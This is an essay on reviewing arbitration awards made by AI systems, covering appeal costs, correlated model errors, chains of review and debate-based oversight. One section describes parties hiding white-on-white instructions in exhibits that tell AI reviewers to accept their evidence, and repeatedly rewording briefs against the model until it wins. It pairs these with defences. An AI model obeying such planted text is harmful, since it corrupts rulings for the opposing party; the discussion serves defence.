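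Another participant in the same discussion objected to charging for human review at all, because parties would have to pay to have a person involved, which is a legitimate thing to want. The objection is strong where a company imposed the AI system on its customers, but weaker where both sides chose a cheaper decision and knew what an appeal would cost.

There is a good argument that the institution should pay for appeals that succeed. The winner of the first award did not cause the AI system's mistake, and an institution that bears the cost has a reason to reduce its errors. The expense could be modest. An appeal costs $2,500 if a single arbitrator spends five hours on it at $500 an hour. In the example, about 43 appeals change the result, so refunding their cost would add about $108 to the price of each of the 1,000 awards. But the institution would also save money if the appeal arbitrators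 rarely changed awards, so it should not have sole control over choosing them.

Making every appeal free would cost much more and might correct no more mistakes. If losers then appealed 80% of the wrong awards and 40% of the right ones, reviewers would handle 432 appeals instead of 140 and leave about 47 wrong awards uncorrected, almost the same number as before. Free appeals may still be justified for consumers and employees, who often can't pay a deposit. In employment disputes, the American Arbitration Association already charges the company a reduced filing fee of $3,250 and charges the employee no filing fee.

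An appeal also delays payment, which may be the main reason a party that owes money would file one. Under the association's rules, nobody can enforce the first award while the appeal is pending. A company that owes $500,000 and borrows at 10% a year saves about $11,000 in interest from an 82-day delay, enough to cover the filing fee and part of the panel's bill. The appeal clause should therefore require interest at a commercial rate and let the panel order the appellant to deposit the sum it owes.

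## Using another AI system to review the award

An appeal to a human arbitrator costs too much for a dispute like John LaPaglia's, in which about $3,267 was at stake. A second AI system can read a short file in minutes for little money, so an institution could afford to check every award, including those the loser would never appeal. The check is useful only if the second system catches the first one's errors.

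If the second system issues the final ruling itself, the award is fully automated and raises the same doubts about enforcement. AI review therefore fits most easily before a human arbitrator signs the award, or as an aid to a human who decides an appeal.

### Five designs

The simplest design is to run the same system on the same file again. Because its answers can vary, repeated runs show how consistent the result is. If the builder in the late-notice dispute wins in 11 of 20 runs, the system has no stable answer and a person should decide.

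Running the same system several times does not correct a misreading that it makes consistently, though. If a system reaches the right result on a particular file in 60% of its runs, the majority of three runs will be right about 65% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of its runs, the majority will be right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single run. The runs may also differ less than an institution would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the model's settings and instructions did not solve the problem.

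A second design is a panel of three machines, or of two machines and a human, which Marrow, Karol and Kuyan propose in *Artificial Intelligence and Arbitration* (2020). Both versions resemble an ordinary three-member tribunal. A panel of machines makes most sense if different companies trained them on different data, because a flaw in one system is then less likely to appear in the others. If a mixed panel decides by majority, two machines that agree can outvote the human, whose vote therefore decides only the cases on which the machines disagree.

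An institution could instead let an ordinary system decide first and keep a more capable one for appeals. This saves money if the better system is expensive to run and only some losers appeal. But if the better system decides every case afresh, the first ruling adds nothing, and the parties should have used the better system from the start.

Two systems can also argue opposite sides before a human. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) describes a simple version in which an AI system drafts a separate opinion for each possible outcome, and the judge reads them all and adopts the most persuasive one. In the late-notice dispute, the system would dismiss the claim as late in one draft and look for an excuse in the other, where it might find section 245 of the *Restatement*. The human still has to know the file, but comparing drafts helps them notice omissions, which a reviewer of a single draft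 tends to miss. It helps most when one side has no lawyer or never responds, since nobody else will have put that side's case.

In the last design, an AI system screens cases and sends unusual ones to people. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, by Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, describes an example in Chinese courts. Before a judge decides, an AI system presents similar earlier cases. If the proposed outcome departs significantly from past data, the system issues an "abnormal judgment warning". The courts wanted more consistent judgments. Senior colleagues had previously reviewed them, but this was impractical and undermined the judge who had heard the case. The description of the warning is based on a 2019 article, so current practice may differ.

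Such a screen leaves the decision with a person and costs little per case. It could work well in the late-notice dispute, because a draft that dismissed the claim would stand out from the closest awards in the illustrative archive. But it detects only unusual awards, so it misses one that repeats a common mistake and may flag a correct award on a new kind of clause. A judge who expects a warning may also choose the usual result to avoid explaining a different one. Chesterman and colleagues describe the underlying danger as a shift from making decisions to predicting them.

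### How anyone would know that the reviewer is better

A reviewer that is less accurate than the first decision-maker does harm. Suppose the first system is wrong on 4% of cases and the reviewing system on 8%, their errors are independent, and each dispute has only two possible results. If the reviewer replaces every award it disagrees with, then out of 1,000 awards it will correct about 37 wrong ones and replace about 77 right ones with wrong ones. The institution therefore needs evidence of the reviewer's accuracy before giving it any power.

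*Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) sets out three ways to show that a robot judge is more accurate than a human one: the consensus, comparison and process paths. Each could also support a claim that one AI system can correct another.

On the consensus path, everyone concerned accepts that the machine is more accurate. Hasday's example is the radar system that calls balls and strikes in baseball. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even critics of the machine concede that it is more accurate. In one version that the minor leagues tested, a human umpire called the pitches and teams could appeal a limited number of calls to the machine, which then decided them.

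Even in baseball the consensus has limits, because people can agree on where the ball went and still disagree about how to apply the rule. Under the written rule, a pitch that just clips the bottom of the three-dimensional strike zone is arguably a strike, but human umpires usually call it a ball, and players and fans expect them to. Parties to an arbitration could likewise readily accept a machine's answer on whether the sums add up, how many days passed or whether a cited decision exists, but they have no comparable reason to accept its answer on whether a portal failure excuses a late notice.

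The comparison path measures both decision-makers against an outside standard, such as the number of crimes in studies of bail. Hasday cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing as many defendants as the judges did. He thinks the method is hard to use in any field of law, including bail. It is even harder to use in arbitration, because no later event reveals who should have won.

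Hasday therefore proposes a different comparison, which is to give the AI system cases that lower judges have decided and check how often it reaches the result that human appeal judges later reached. If it matches them more often than the lower judges did, it is arguably more accurate. An arbitral institution would have trouble copying this. Few awards are appealed on the merits, and those are unrepresentative because the losing parties chose which ones to appeal. Many appeal panels also defer to the first decision on the facts, so an award upheld on appeal may still be wrong. And if the appeal decision is public, the AI system may have been trained on it and may reproduce the result from its training data.

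The process path is to examine whether the way the machine reaches its decision makes accuracy likely. Hasday relies on the Condorcet Jury Theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, the majority is right more often than a single member, and more often still as the group grows. For example, if 11 such judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. An AI system that could reliably reproduce the majority vote of qualified judges would therefore be right more often than any one of them.

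When each member is more likely to be wrong than right, as with the system that was right in 40% of its runs, the theorem implies that adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that members err independently, but judges who went to the same law schools and read the same textbooks may share mistakes. Hasday also suggests a society of robot appeal judges that deliberate with one another, though he concedes that this may be science fiction for now. Deliberation alone would not make the judges' errors independent, since one system could persuade the others to adopt its mistake.

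### Volokh's test of persuasion

Volokh would judge an AI system by its output rather than its method. He proposes a contest in which the system and, say, ten average human performers complete the same ten tasks. A panel of experts then grades the work without knowing which entries came from the system. If the system does at least as well as the average human, it is good enough to replace one. The standard depends on the job, so a system that hears appeals would have to match the average appeal arbitrator. The contest can also test whether human editing improves the system's work, by comparing edited and unedited versions.

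For questions of law, and for applying law to facts, the graders would decide which opinion persuades them. Volokh uses persuasiveness as the test because people disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and one person may find several answers defensible. The system uses the same test to choose a result. If *M*(*r*) is the most persuasive opinion it can write for result *r*, and *P* measures how persuasive an opinion is, the system picks the result with the highest *P*(*M*(*r*)).

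Volokh recognises that persuading people is different from being right, and quotes Cicero's warning about eloquence without wisdom. He answers that the graders would be retired judges with decades of experience in resisting advocates, and that if such a panel accepts an opinion over the alternatives, nobody can reasonably ask more of that opinion.

That answer works well for open questions, such as whether a manager's conduct amounted to gross mismanagement, but much less well when an opinion leaves something out. If the builder emailed its notice on day 10 and neither the award nor the reviewing opinion mentions the email, experienced judges who read only the opinions can find both persuasive. The method also gets less reliable as the writing improves. If a system can write an excellent opinion for either side, its best opinions for the two sides will be close in quality, and a small difference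 in polish could decide the case.

Volokh wants a different test for findings of fact. Contestants would watch recorded testimony from witnesses who are lying, truthful or mistaken, and the organisers would score their findings against the truth. A test of a reviewing system should cover both fact and law. For facts, dates and sums, it can use files with known answers. For contested questions of law, the graders should receive the whole file and an opinion for each side, so that they can notice what an opinion omits.

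The test should also count reversals, since they are what the reviewer contributes. Suppose an institution runs a reviewer on 200 closed cases. The reviewer disagrees with the award in 20 of them, and experienced arbitrators side with the reviewer in 13 of those 20. A reviewer whose reversals were right only half the time would score at least 13 out of 20 in about one test in eight, so the institution needs a larger test before it can rely on the result. That test also needs an independent view of who should have won, which Arbitrus.ai's own test lacked.

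### Correlated errors

How useful a panel of AI systems is depends on correlated errors, which are mistakes that several systems make on the same cases. The following illustrative figures apply the 8% error rate from the earlier examples to each of three AI systems. Each dispute has two possible results, so two systems that are both wrong must agree.

If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two systems are wrong or when all three are:

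3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%

Now suppose that 60% of each system's errors are common to all three. On 4.8% of cases every system is wrong, and no vote can help. On the other 95.2%, each system errs separately at a rate of about 3.36%, which keeps its total at 8%. The majority is then wrong on:

0.048 + 0.952 × (3 × 0.0336² × 0.9664 + 0.0336³) ≈ 5.1%

A panel cuts errors by little more than a third, although it seems to cut them by more than three-quarters. Adding systems that share the same errors cannot bring the error rate below 4.8%.

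Common errors also make a panel's unanimity weaker evidence that its ruling is correct. About one unanimous ruling in 1,500 is wrong when errors are independent, compared with about one in 19 with the common errors. The panel is also unanimous more often, in 91% of cases instead of 78%.

The table applies both assumptions to 1,000 cases. As in the appeal examples, human reviewers correct 80% of the wrong awards they see and wrongly change 5% of the right ones, and informed losers appeal 60% of wrong awards and 10% of right ones. The last column assumes common errors.

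| Arrangement | Wrong awards left, independent errors | Wrong awards left, 60% common errors | Cases that a human decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, no review | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Majority of three systems | 18 | 51 | 0 |
| Two systems, with a human where they disagree | 25 | 57 | 62 |
| One system, with human appeals by informed losers | 46 | 46 | 140 |
| Majority of three systems, then human appeals by informed losers | 14 | 31 | 126 |

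The third row also describes Marrow, Karol and Kuyan's panel of two machines and a human. The human does not decide the roughly 48 cases in which both machines make the same mistake. The losing party can appeal in those cases, so human appeals alone do slightly better than three machines when errors overlap this much. Combining the two does best, and it needs fewer appeals because the panel has already removed some wrong awards.

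These results assume that human reviewers catch the errors the machines share as often as any others. If people find the same misreadings natural, or the reviewer relies on the machines' agreement, appeals will catch fewer of these errors. The human rates, like the other figures, are invented, and an institution would have to measure its own.

### What researchers have measured

Kim and colleagues measured how much the answers of more than 350 language models overlapped. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

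| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. The 60% on the second leaderboard is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both err, whereas the 60% in the panel example is the share of one system's errors that the others also make. The finding shows that models tend towards the same mistakes, but it doesn't provide the figure an institution would need for the calculation.

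Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture gave the same wrong answers more often, but choosing models from different companies did not guarantee different errors. On the Stanford leaderboard, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

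More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. This makes it harder to choose a panel, because the three best systems may also be the three that share the most errors. Replacing one of them with a weaker but more independent system could improve the majority's decisions. Whether it does depends on the systems' error rates and how much their errors overlap, so the institution has to test the actual combination.

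A third dataset is closer to legal judgment because its answers are matters of opinion. Twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés suited various jobs, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. The models tended to differ from the researchers in the same direction as each other. The researchers may have misjudged some of the applicants, just as an arbitrator could be wrong when three AI systems disagree with them.

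Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm screened the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter that the model ranked highest. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates, so the models were not always wrong to agree, but the simulation shows how little additional opinions can change when the systems are similar.

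A model grading another model's answers marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if it got the question wrong itself. In Kim and colleagues' data, judging models therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A weak reviewing system would likewise find fault with a strong system's award where the award was right and the reviewer was wrong.

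Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judging models favour models that resemble them. Nine models graded written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. Yet the small Qwen model was the weaker of the two, answering 41% of multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly, compared with 51% for the Llama model.

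The preference extended beyond models from the same family. All nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An institution that stops a system from reviewing its own drafts therefore removes only part of the bias.

To measure resemblance, Goel and colleagues started from a formula that separates real overlap from the agreement that accurate systems show anyway:

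similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of 0 means the two systems agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. In the panel example, two independent systems would agree on about 85.3% of cases because each is usually right. With 60% common errors, they agree on about 93.8%, so their similarity is 0.58. The full measure also uses the probability a model assigns to each possible answer.

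They found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Companies have since updated or replaced the model families they used as judges, and results on exam questions are a limited guide to how models handle construction contracts. But if the trend has continued, newer systems will make fewer mistakes and have a larger proportion of them in common.

The study of European Court of Human Rights analyses and Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment also suggest overlap on legal material, although neither measured shared errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro come from rival companies but were equally strict in the car-accident cases. Two such systems might both dismiss the builder's claim, in which case the second would confirm the result without testing it.

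### Shared vendors, planted text and updates

Two arbitration services can run on the same underlying model, so a clause that requires "a different AI provider" for the review could send the award back to the same model under another name. The clause should require a different underlying model, and the institution should disclose which models it uses. Shared tools cause the same problem. If both systems search the same legal database and it lacks the leading decision, both will miss it, even if their makers trained them differently.

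A party can also hide instructions to AI systems in its exhibits. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they analyse as one stream of text, so a model may treat a sentence in an exhibit as an instruction. A party could add a line telling any AI system to accept its evidence, printed in white on a white page so that people would not see it. The reviewing system reads the same exhibit and may follow the same instruction as the system that made the award. Volokh considers hacking and the exploitation of unexpected glitches the main practical concern about AI judges, and accepts such judges only if their operators can protect them adequately.

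The institution can defend against hidden text by converting every document to an image and giving the systems only the words a person can see. It can also show each side the exact text that the systems received. It is harder to stop a party with access to the same model from running its brief hundreds of times, changing the wording until it wins. If the party knows which system will be used for the appeal, it can test its wording on that system too. To make this harder, the institution could publish a list of approved reviewing systems and draw one at random after the parties have filed their last submissions.

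If the vendor replaces the model between the award and the appeal, the new version may reach a different result. That difference alone does not show whether the award was wrong or the model merely changed. The institution should keep the version, settings, instructions and documents from the first decision, and its contract should require the vendor to keep that version available until the time for appeal and annulment has passed. The reviewer can then rerun the original version to check whether it gives the same result before turning to a different system.

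A test result also applies only to the version tested. If the vendor updates the reviewing system, its error rate and its overlap with the first system may change, so the institution has to test the pair again.

### When AI review adds something

The first condition is that tests show the two systems make different mistakes. An institution can run both on the same closed cases, with results that experienced arbitrators have checked, and count the cases that both get wrong. If each system were wrong on 8% of 500 cases, each would make 40 mistakes. They would share about 3 of these if their errors were independent, and 24 if 60% of their errors overlapped. An institution that finds 24 shared errors should expect little from the second system and spend its money on something else, such as making human appeals cheaper.

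The second system must also be right in most of the cases where it disagrees with the first. If testing cannot show this, the second system should have no power to change an award, though a human arbitrator can still use its disagreements to decide where to look. The second system should decide the case from the file before it receives the draft award, so that the two opinions stay separate. The institution should treat a disagreement as a reason to reopen the documents, but agreement is only weak evidence that the result is right.

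AI review is most useful where human review would otherwise not happen. In claims for unpaid bills, few debtors appeal, and nobody can afford to have a person read every file. A screen that picks out doubtful awards can substitute for the missing appeals. In the illustrative figures, a second system that flags every award it disagrees with would flag about 39% of the wrong awards, even though the two systems share some errors, and only about 3% of the right ones. Human review of the 62 flagged awards per 1,000 would leave 57 wrong awards, compared with 62 if people reviewed all 1,000.

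Well-advised companies can usually spot a bad award themselves, so they need such a screen less. For them, AI review is most useful before the arbitrator signs, when a mistake is very easy to correct. In the arbitration clause, the parties should agree to the review, which model will do it, and what happens if that model reaches a different conclusion from the arbitrator. Chesterman and colleagues compare using AI systems to police other AI systems to industry self-regulation, which can help to set standards but still needs outside oversight by publicly accountable people. The clause should therefore name a person to decide when the systems reach different conclusions.

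## Deciding where the chain of review ends

If two AI systems disagree about an award and the arbitration clause names a person to decide, that person's decision is final. But people make mistakes too, so someone could ask for that decision to be reviewed as well. This is the regress of review. If an AI ruling needs review because it may be wrong, then the reviewer's ruling needs review for the same reason, whether the reviewer is a person or another AI system, and so does every ruling after that. If this argument were sound, no award could ever become binding.

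The argument mixes the question of whose decision is final with the question of how anyone knows that the last reviewer is right. The parties or a legislature can answer the first by making a rule, but answering the second takes evidence.

### Finality in human courts

The law gives the highest human courts the last word without requiring proof that their judges are right. The best-known statement of this is Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953). Prisoners sentenced to death in North Carolina had lost in the state courts and asked federal judges to examine whether their trials had been fair. Jackson agreed that they should lose, and explained why he distrusted repeated review. He denied that the justices were final because they were infallible, and wrote that "we are infallible only because we are final". He argued that a court reviewing another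 court's decisions reverses some of them because judges have different outlooks, and that a reversal does not prove the higher court has done better justice. A "super-Supreme Court", he wrote, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

Jackson also had practical objections. A California court had sentenced a man named Adamson to death in 1944, and he was still bringing proceedings in 1949, after the state's highest court and the U.S. Supreme Court had both upheld his conviction. Jackson thought that the number of such petitions made each review superficial, since no justice could study them all closely.

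A rule that ends review makes unjust results final along with just ones, as a companion case shows. Two men named Daniels, also sentenced to death, had 60 days to deliver their appeal papers, and their lawyers delivered them by hand on day 61. The state's highest court refused to hear the appeal, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the missed deadline also barred the men from the federal courts. Justice Felix Frankfurter pointed out in dissent that papers mailed on day 60 would have been on time even if they had arrived on day 61. The builder in the late-notice dispute could lose $80,000 in a similar way.

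Jackson did not get everything he wanted. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)*, the decision often gets credit for widening federal review of state trials.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated finality from infallibility. In a game with an official scorer, the players must accept the scorer's ruling, but the scorer can still misapply the scoring rule. Hart contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, Hart accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that it turns law into a game of this second kind.

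Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, argues that the usual understanding of this distinction leads to a contradiction. If officials must carry out a final ruling that is legally mistaken, it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. He tests three solutions and finds that none supports Hart's distinction.

The parties must obey the final award, but the institution that reviews awards can still record whether experienced arbitrators would have reached the same result on the same file. If it treated every final award as correct by definition, the last reviewer's recorded error rate would always be zero, and nobody would have a reason to improve the final review.

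### Giving a machine the last word

A decision is final because a rule makes it final, so the parties can write a clause that makes an AI system's decision final. A court may refuse to enforce the resulting award, but the problem of who reviews the last reviewer is no worse than when that reviewer is a person.

Volokh suggests a gradual route, which he calls the AI Promotion. An AI system first drafts opinions for judges. If the judges consistently adopt its drafts, it makes sense to let the system decide alone, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. But automation bias can also lead people to adopt drafts consistently, and a system would be promoted fastest where arbitrators signed its drafts without reading them. Promotion also ends the human decisions that supplied the evidence for it, so an institution that adopts this route should keep sending some cases to people who decide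 them without seeing the system's answer.

A human final reviewer offers accountability and a personal stake in the law, which accuracy alone does not provide. An institution can question an arbitrator about a bad ruling, remove them from its roster and stop appointing them, which gives the arbitrator a personal reason to take care. A vendor can withdraw a faulty model, but the model has nothing to lose. An arbitrator also lives under the same law as the parties and may one day have to rely on a similar contract.

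These advantages are weaker in arbitration than in a public court, because confidentiality shields a careless arbitrator from criticism. The institution can also take responsibility for a machine's mistakes, for example by paying for successful appeals. The case for giving a human the last word is therefore strongest where that person is identifiable, gives reasons and can lose the position, and weak where an anonymous reviewer approves rulings in bulk.

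### What another tier of review achieves

Some simple arithmetic shows how little extra tiers can add. The figures are illustrative and start from the earlier example, in which 8% of signed awards are wrong. Suppose that every tier reviews every award, corrects 80% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the right ones. If *w* is the share of wrong awards before a review, the share afterwards is:

0.2*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*)

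The last column of the table is for better reviewers, who correct 90% of wrong awards and wrongly change only 1% of right ones.

| Tiers of review | Wrong awards, ordinary reviewers | Share of the last tier's changes that were improvements | Wrong awards, better reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | — | 8.0% |
| One | 6.2% | 58% | 1.7% |
| Two | 5.9% | 51% | 1.2% |
| Three | 5.9% | 50% | 1.1% |

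With ordinary reviewers, the error rate settles at about 5.9%. At that level, each new tier corrects about 47 awards in 1,000 and makes about 47 correct ones wrong. This illustrates Jackson's point about reversals, because the tier reverses about 94 results without changing the total number of mistakes.

If reviewers correct a share *c* of wrong awards and spoil a share *s* of right ones, the floor is:

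*s* ÷ (*c* + *s*)

The floor is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 5.9%, for ordinary reviewers and 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.1%, for the better ones. It doesn't depend on the first system's error rate. If the first system were wrong in only 3% of cases, one round of ordinary review would raise the error rate to about 5.5%.

Once the error rate of rulings is below the lowest rate a reviewer can achieve, a further check does harm. The argument for an endless chain of review therefore fails, because it assumes that a ruling needs a check whenever it may be wrong.

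The calculation overstates the benefit of the second tier, because it assumes that new reviewers catch 80% of the errors that the first reviewers missed. They would catch fewer if their errors were correlated with those of the first reviewers. If the second tier made exactly the same judgments as the first, the error rate would stay at 6.2%. So 1,000 additional reviews by ordinary reviewers remove about three wrong awards at best.

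Using better reviewers reduces errors much more than adding another tier of review. One review by the better reviewers leaves 1.7% of awards wrong, which ordinary reviewers could not match in any number of rounds. If ordinary reviewers go first and better ones second, 1.6% of awards end up wrong. In the reverse order, 5.3% do, because the ordinary reviewers wrongly change many awards that the better ones got right.

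The order matters most when a human has the last word. Suppose the better reviewer is an AI system and the human above it performs like an ordinary reviewer. If the human decides every case again, wrong awards rise from about 17 to 53 in 1,000. If the human hears only appeals from informed losers, at the rates assumed earlier, wrong awards fall to about 14 in 1,000. So the human can keep the last word without reducing accuracy, provided they use it only when a party appeals.

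### Knowing whether the last reviewer is right

All of this depends on knowing how often reviewers correct wrong awards and spoil right ones, and an institution can't learn that from the chain itself. In the example, the second tier of ordinary reviewers changes about 97 awards in 1,000 and leaves 59 wrong. Bad reviewers who corrected only 20% of wrong awards and spoiled 9% of right ones would leave 134 wrong, but the institution would see the same number of reversals.

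*Golem.AI* (Blunt, 2025) connects this problem to the experimenter's regress, an idea that the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch popularised in their 1993 book *The Golem*. Scientists can tell whether a new instrument works only by checking that it gives the correct result, but they may need a working instrument to find out what the correct result is.

Blunt finds two versions of this circle in AI decision systems. Developers often train a system on past human decisions and then test whether it predicts such decisions. A good score shows that the system matches people, but people are sometimes wrong or biased, and the system may repeat their mistakes on a much larger scale. Other developers want a system that decides better than people. They can't test it against the ordinary human decisions they are trying to improve on, and many decisions have no other agreed standard.

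A developer could train the system on the decisions of unusually careful people, so that it gives careful answers quickly. Blunt replies that this only means trusting those people instead, and nobody has shown that their decisions are better. Scientists face a similar circle, which they escape through debate and provisional agreement on what counts as a valid result. Blunt thinks AI decision systems need a similar process, with public scrutiny and human judgment about contested values.

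His argument is strong for open questions, but some parts of an award, such as sums, dates and quotations, have answers that don't depend on any reviewer's opinion. For these, the planted-error tests described earlier can measure how often the last reviewer catches mistakes and how often they spoil sound awards. A test on 200 plainly right awards would usually distinguish a reviewer who spoils 1% of them (about two) from one who spoils 5% (about ten).

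Facts that emerge later provide another check. Server records may show that the owner's portal was working after all, or a witness may admit to lying. Such discoveries are too rare and unrepresentative for estimating an error rate, but they can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test for.

For contested questions, the institution needs experienced arbitrators to decide a sample of cases without seeing the award or each other's answers. These arbitrators are less accurate than the system they are measuring, which is a problem if the institution relies on only one of them. Suppose 11 awards in 1,000 are wrong, and an auditor recognises 80% of wrong awards but also rejects 5% of right ones. The auditor would reject about 58 awards, of which only nine would be wrong.

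Three such auditors can do much better if they make different mistakes. If the institution counts an award as wrong only when all three reject it, it will flag about six awards in 1,000, nearly all of them truly wrong. This rule misses about half of the wrong awards, but the institution can estimate that share by planting errors and adjust for it. Such auditors can therefore measure a system that makes fewer mistakes than any of them.

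This does not fully answer Blunt. If all three auditors learned the same mistaken reading of notice clauses, their agreement will hide the mistake. Where the law leaves a question open, their answers show only what experienced arbitrators would accept. That is a smaller problem in arbitration than in criminal sentencing, because many parties who choose arbitration want the judgment of experienced people in their trade.

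### Whether debate helps a weaker judge

A person with the final say over a more capable AI system may have to judge arguments that they could not have produced. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed addressing this with a debate in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, chooses between them. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

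Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and several AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the people started with a false general belief about the topic. In a separate comparison, called consultancy, one AI adviser argued for a single answer and the judge asked it questions.

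| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people choose the correct statement, while a single adviser did not. But people still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. The study spread 507 participants over five conditions, so the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and a single adviser could be due to chance. An arbitrator who hears two AI systems argue can expect some help in finding mistakes, but may still miss some.

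Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, Gemma got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed a decline that was not statistically significant. Increasing a panel from three AI judges to seven brought no reliable gain.

When seven copies of one model discussed the answer, minority judges who were right gave up the right answer in 16.5% of cases, while those who were wrong adopted it in only 8.6%. In panels that mixed models, those who were right gave it up in 11.1% of cases, and those who were wrong adopted it in 27.8%. The mixed panels also gave the judges different personas, so the study can't show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

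The test was simpler than an arbitration. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without experts to verify them, and each question had two short answers. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate had less to add. In a construction dispute, the decisive email would not be in any model's training data, so debate might help an AI judge more.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported clearer results on programming and logic problems, where a computer can check the answer. One AI system proposed a solution, a second criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when they heard only the proposer, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The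 share of wrong solutions they approved also fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Debate made no difference to the score in the other two pairings.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. If this carries over to awards, an institution could save money by giving the human arbitrator one independent critique of the draft, with page references to check, instead of a long argument between machines. However, the evidence covers only five pairings, and there is no automatic way to check the answer in legal reasoning.

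The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a way to reduce the need to judge arguments. A person accepts a model's answer only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. For example, if that chance is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim passes five checks about once in 1,000 attempts. This could work well for dates, sums and citations, but a check for whether a loss was disproportionate is harder to design.

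### Stopping rules

The parties still need a rule that tells them when the case is over. Most of the rules below can be combined.

| Rule | What ends the case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human last word | A named person rules, and nobody in the arbitration reviews the ruling | The person may be less accurate than the system below |
| Fixed number of tiers | The clause allows, for example, one appeal | A mistake by the last panel stands |
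| Rising cost | The next appeal costs more than it is worth | A richer party can continue for longer |
| Agreement of the parties | Both sides accept a ruling, or agreed in advance which ruling would be final | One side may have written the terms |
| Audits of samples | Nothing, since an audit tests the reviewer and leaves individual awards in force | Losers with wrong awards get no correction |

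A fixed number of tiers is the easiest rule to apply. Where informed losers choose which cases to appeal, a second appeal does more than a second review of everything. In the illustrative figures, the first round of appeals covers 140 cases and leaves 46 wrong awards in 1,000. If the losers of those appeals can appeal again, and choose their cases as well as before, 21 more reviews reduce the number to 40. A third round covers about three cases and corrects about one. Even these gains depend on later panels catching errors that the first panel missed. One appeal is enough for most disputes, and a second makes sense only where the stakes justify its cost.

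Some online systems set no limit on appeals and rely on rising fees to end the case. Lehmann's *The New York Convention's Borderline* describes this model, using Kleros as its main example of arbitration on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. An algorithm selects anonymous jurors, who vote without meeting. The loser can in principle keep appealing, but in some of these systems each appeal goes to twice as many jurors and costs more than the last.

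Doubling the jury at each appeal soon makes a further appeal cost more than the amount in dispute. Suppose the first jury has three members and each juror costs $50. The first appeal then costs $300, the second $600 and the fifth $4,800. John LaPaglia, who lost $3,267, would have no financial reason to bring the fifth. In the $80,000 late-notice dispute, the cost first exceeds the amount at stake at the tenth appeal, which would need 3,072 jurors. That dispute is about 24 times as large as LaPaglia's, but it leaves room for only five more appeals. However, fees end the chain when the money runs out, which may have little to do with whether the latest ruling is right.

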